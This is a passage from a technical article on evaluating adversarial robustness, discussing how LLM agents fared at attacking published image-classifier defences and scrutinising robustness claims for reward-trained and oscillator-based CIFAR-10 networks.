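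Many attempts failed before the attack itself began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't build a working forward pass for 20 of the 51 research defences, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an old version of the TensorFlow library. Other failures were mistakes that human testers also make. In one case, the model replaced a step it couldn't differentiate with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels. When a defence gave gradients that were no use to the attack, the model never found the right fix.

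Under this success criterion, even a perfect attacker couldn't reach 100% on the benchmark, because some of the 51 defences are partly robust. One of them is TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 53.08% robust accuracy on a TRADES model that classified 84.92% of clean images correctly. That is above 42.46%, half the clean accuracy, so AutoAttack would have failed by this criterion.

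An agent's failure to break a defence is also weak evidence that the defence is robust. A purifier by Yoon and colleagues had an accuracy of 86.8% on the images from GPT-4o, slightly higher than the 85.3% on unchanged images. The attack did not lower accuracy, so the purifier's robustness remains unknown.

The newest model in these results is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Language models have become much better programmers since then, so current agents could probably achieve far higher rates.

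### Recent defences without adversarial training

Some recent papers claim that training or building a network differently makes it robust without adversarial examples in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with reinforcement learning. The network samples a class from its predicted probabilities and receives a reward if the class is correct.

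A small network trained in this way kept 55.77% accuracy after 250 steps of PGD at an L2 limit of 7, compared with 5.00% for the same architecture with ordinary training. That limit is 14 times the usual one and lets the attacker change every pixel value by 32 brightness steps, so a high accuracy is itself suspicious.

Zou and colleagues found that adversarial images made with the reward-trained network's own gradients left its accuracy at 48.84%, while images made on the ordinary network and transferred to it lowered its accuracy to 8.29%. PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples that existed. Under APGD with cross-entropy, the reward-trained network's accuracy was 16.71%, barely above the ordinary network's 15.42%.

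Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the training disrupts the search without removing the errors. They attribute the disruption to unstable and small gradients. Successive PGD gradients pointed in similar directions on the ordinary network, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the cosine fell to about −0.2 on the reward-trained network, so each step partly undid the one before. Small gradients are a less likely cause, because the paper's L2 attack divides each gradient by its length before taking a step.

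They also combined reward training with adversarial training and describe the result as more robust than adversarial training alone. Under APGD with cross-entropy, the combined network's accuracy was 36.27%, against 24.87% for adversarial training alone. But this network also fails the transfer check, because attacks using its own gradients left its accuracy at 46.91%, while images transferred from the ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 22.56%. An attack that repaired the gradients might shrink its lead.

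The defence in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* passes more of the checks. Its network is made of coupled oscillators that start in random states, and it first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. It classifies 86.81% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the paper reports 76.63% robust accuracy under the random version of AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255. The table shows the paper's other L∞ tests at the same limit.

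| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| PGD images transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Adversarial images made on another network, without any knowledge of the one being tested, fooled it on about 600 more of the 10,000 test images than AutoAttack did. Two other checks gave no reason to doubt the AutoAttack result. Square Attack does worse than the white-box attacks, as it should, and doubling the PGD steps from 50 to 100 changes little.

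The developers report the discrepancy and concede that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. The discrepancy already affects their main comparison, because the predictive training adds 11.65 points to the oscillator network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only 3.54 points, from 67.05% to 70.59%, under the transfer attack.

None of the figures for these two defences comes from an independent adaptive attack. The oscillator network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, and the figure would probably be lower if an image counted as broken whenever either AutoAttack or the transfer attack succeeded on it.
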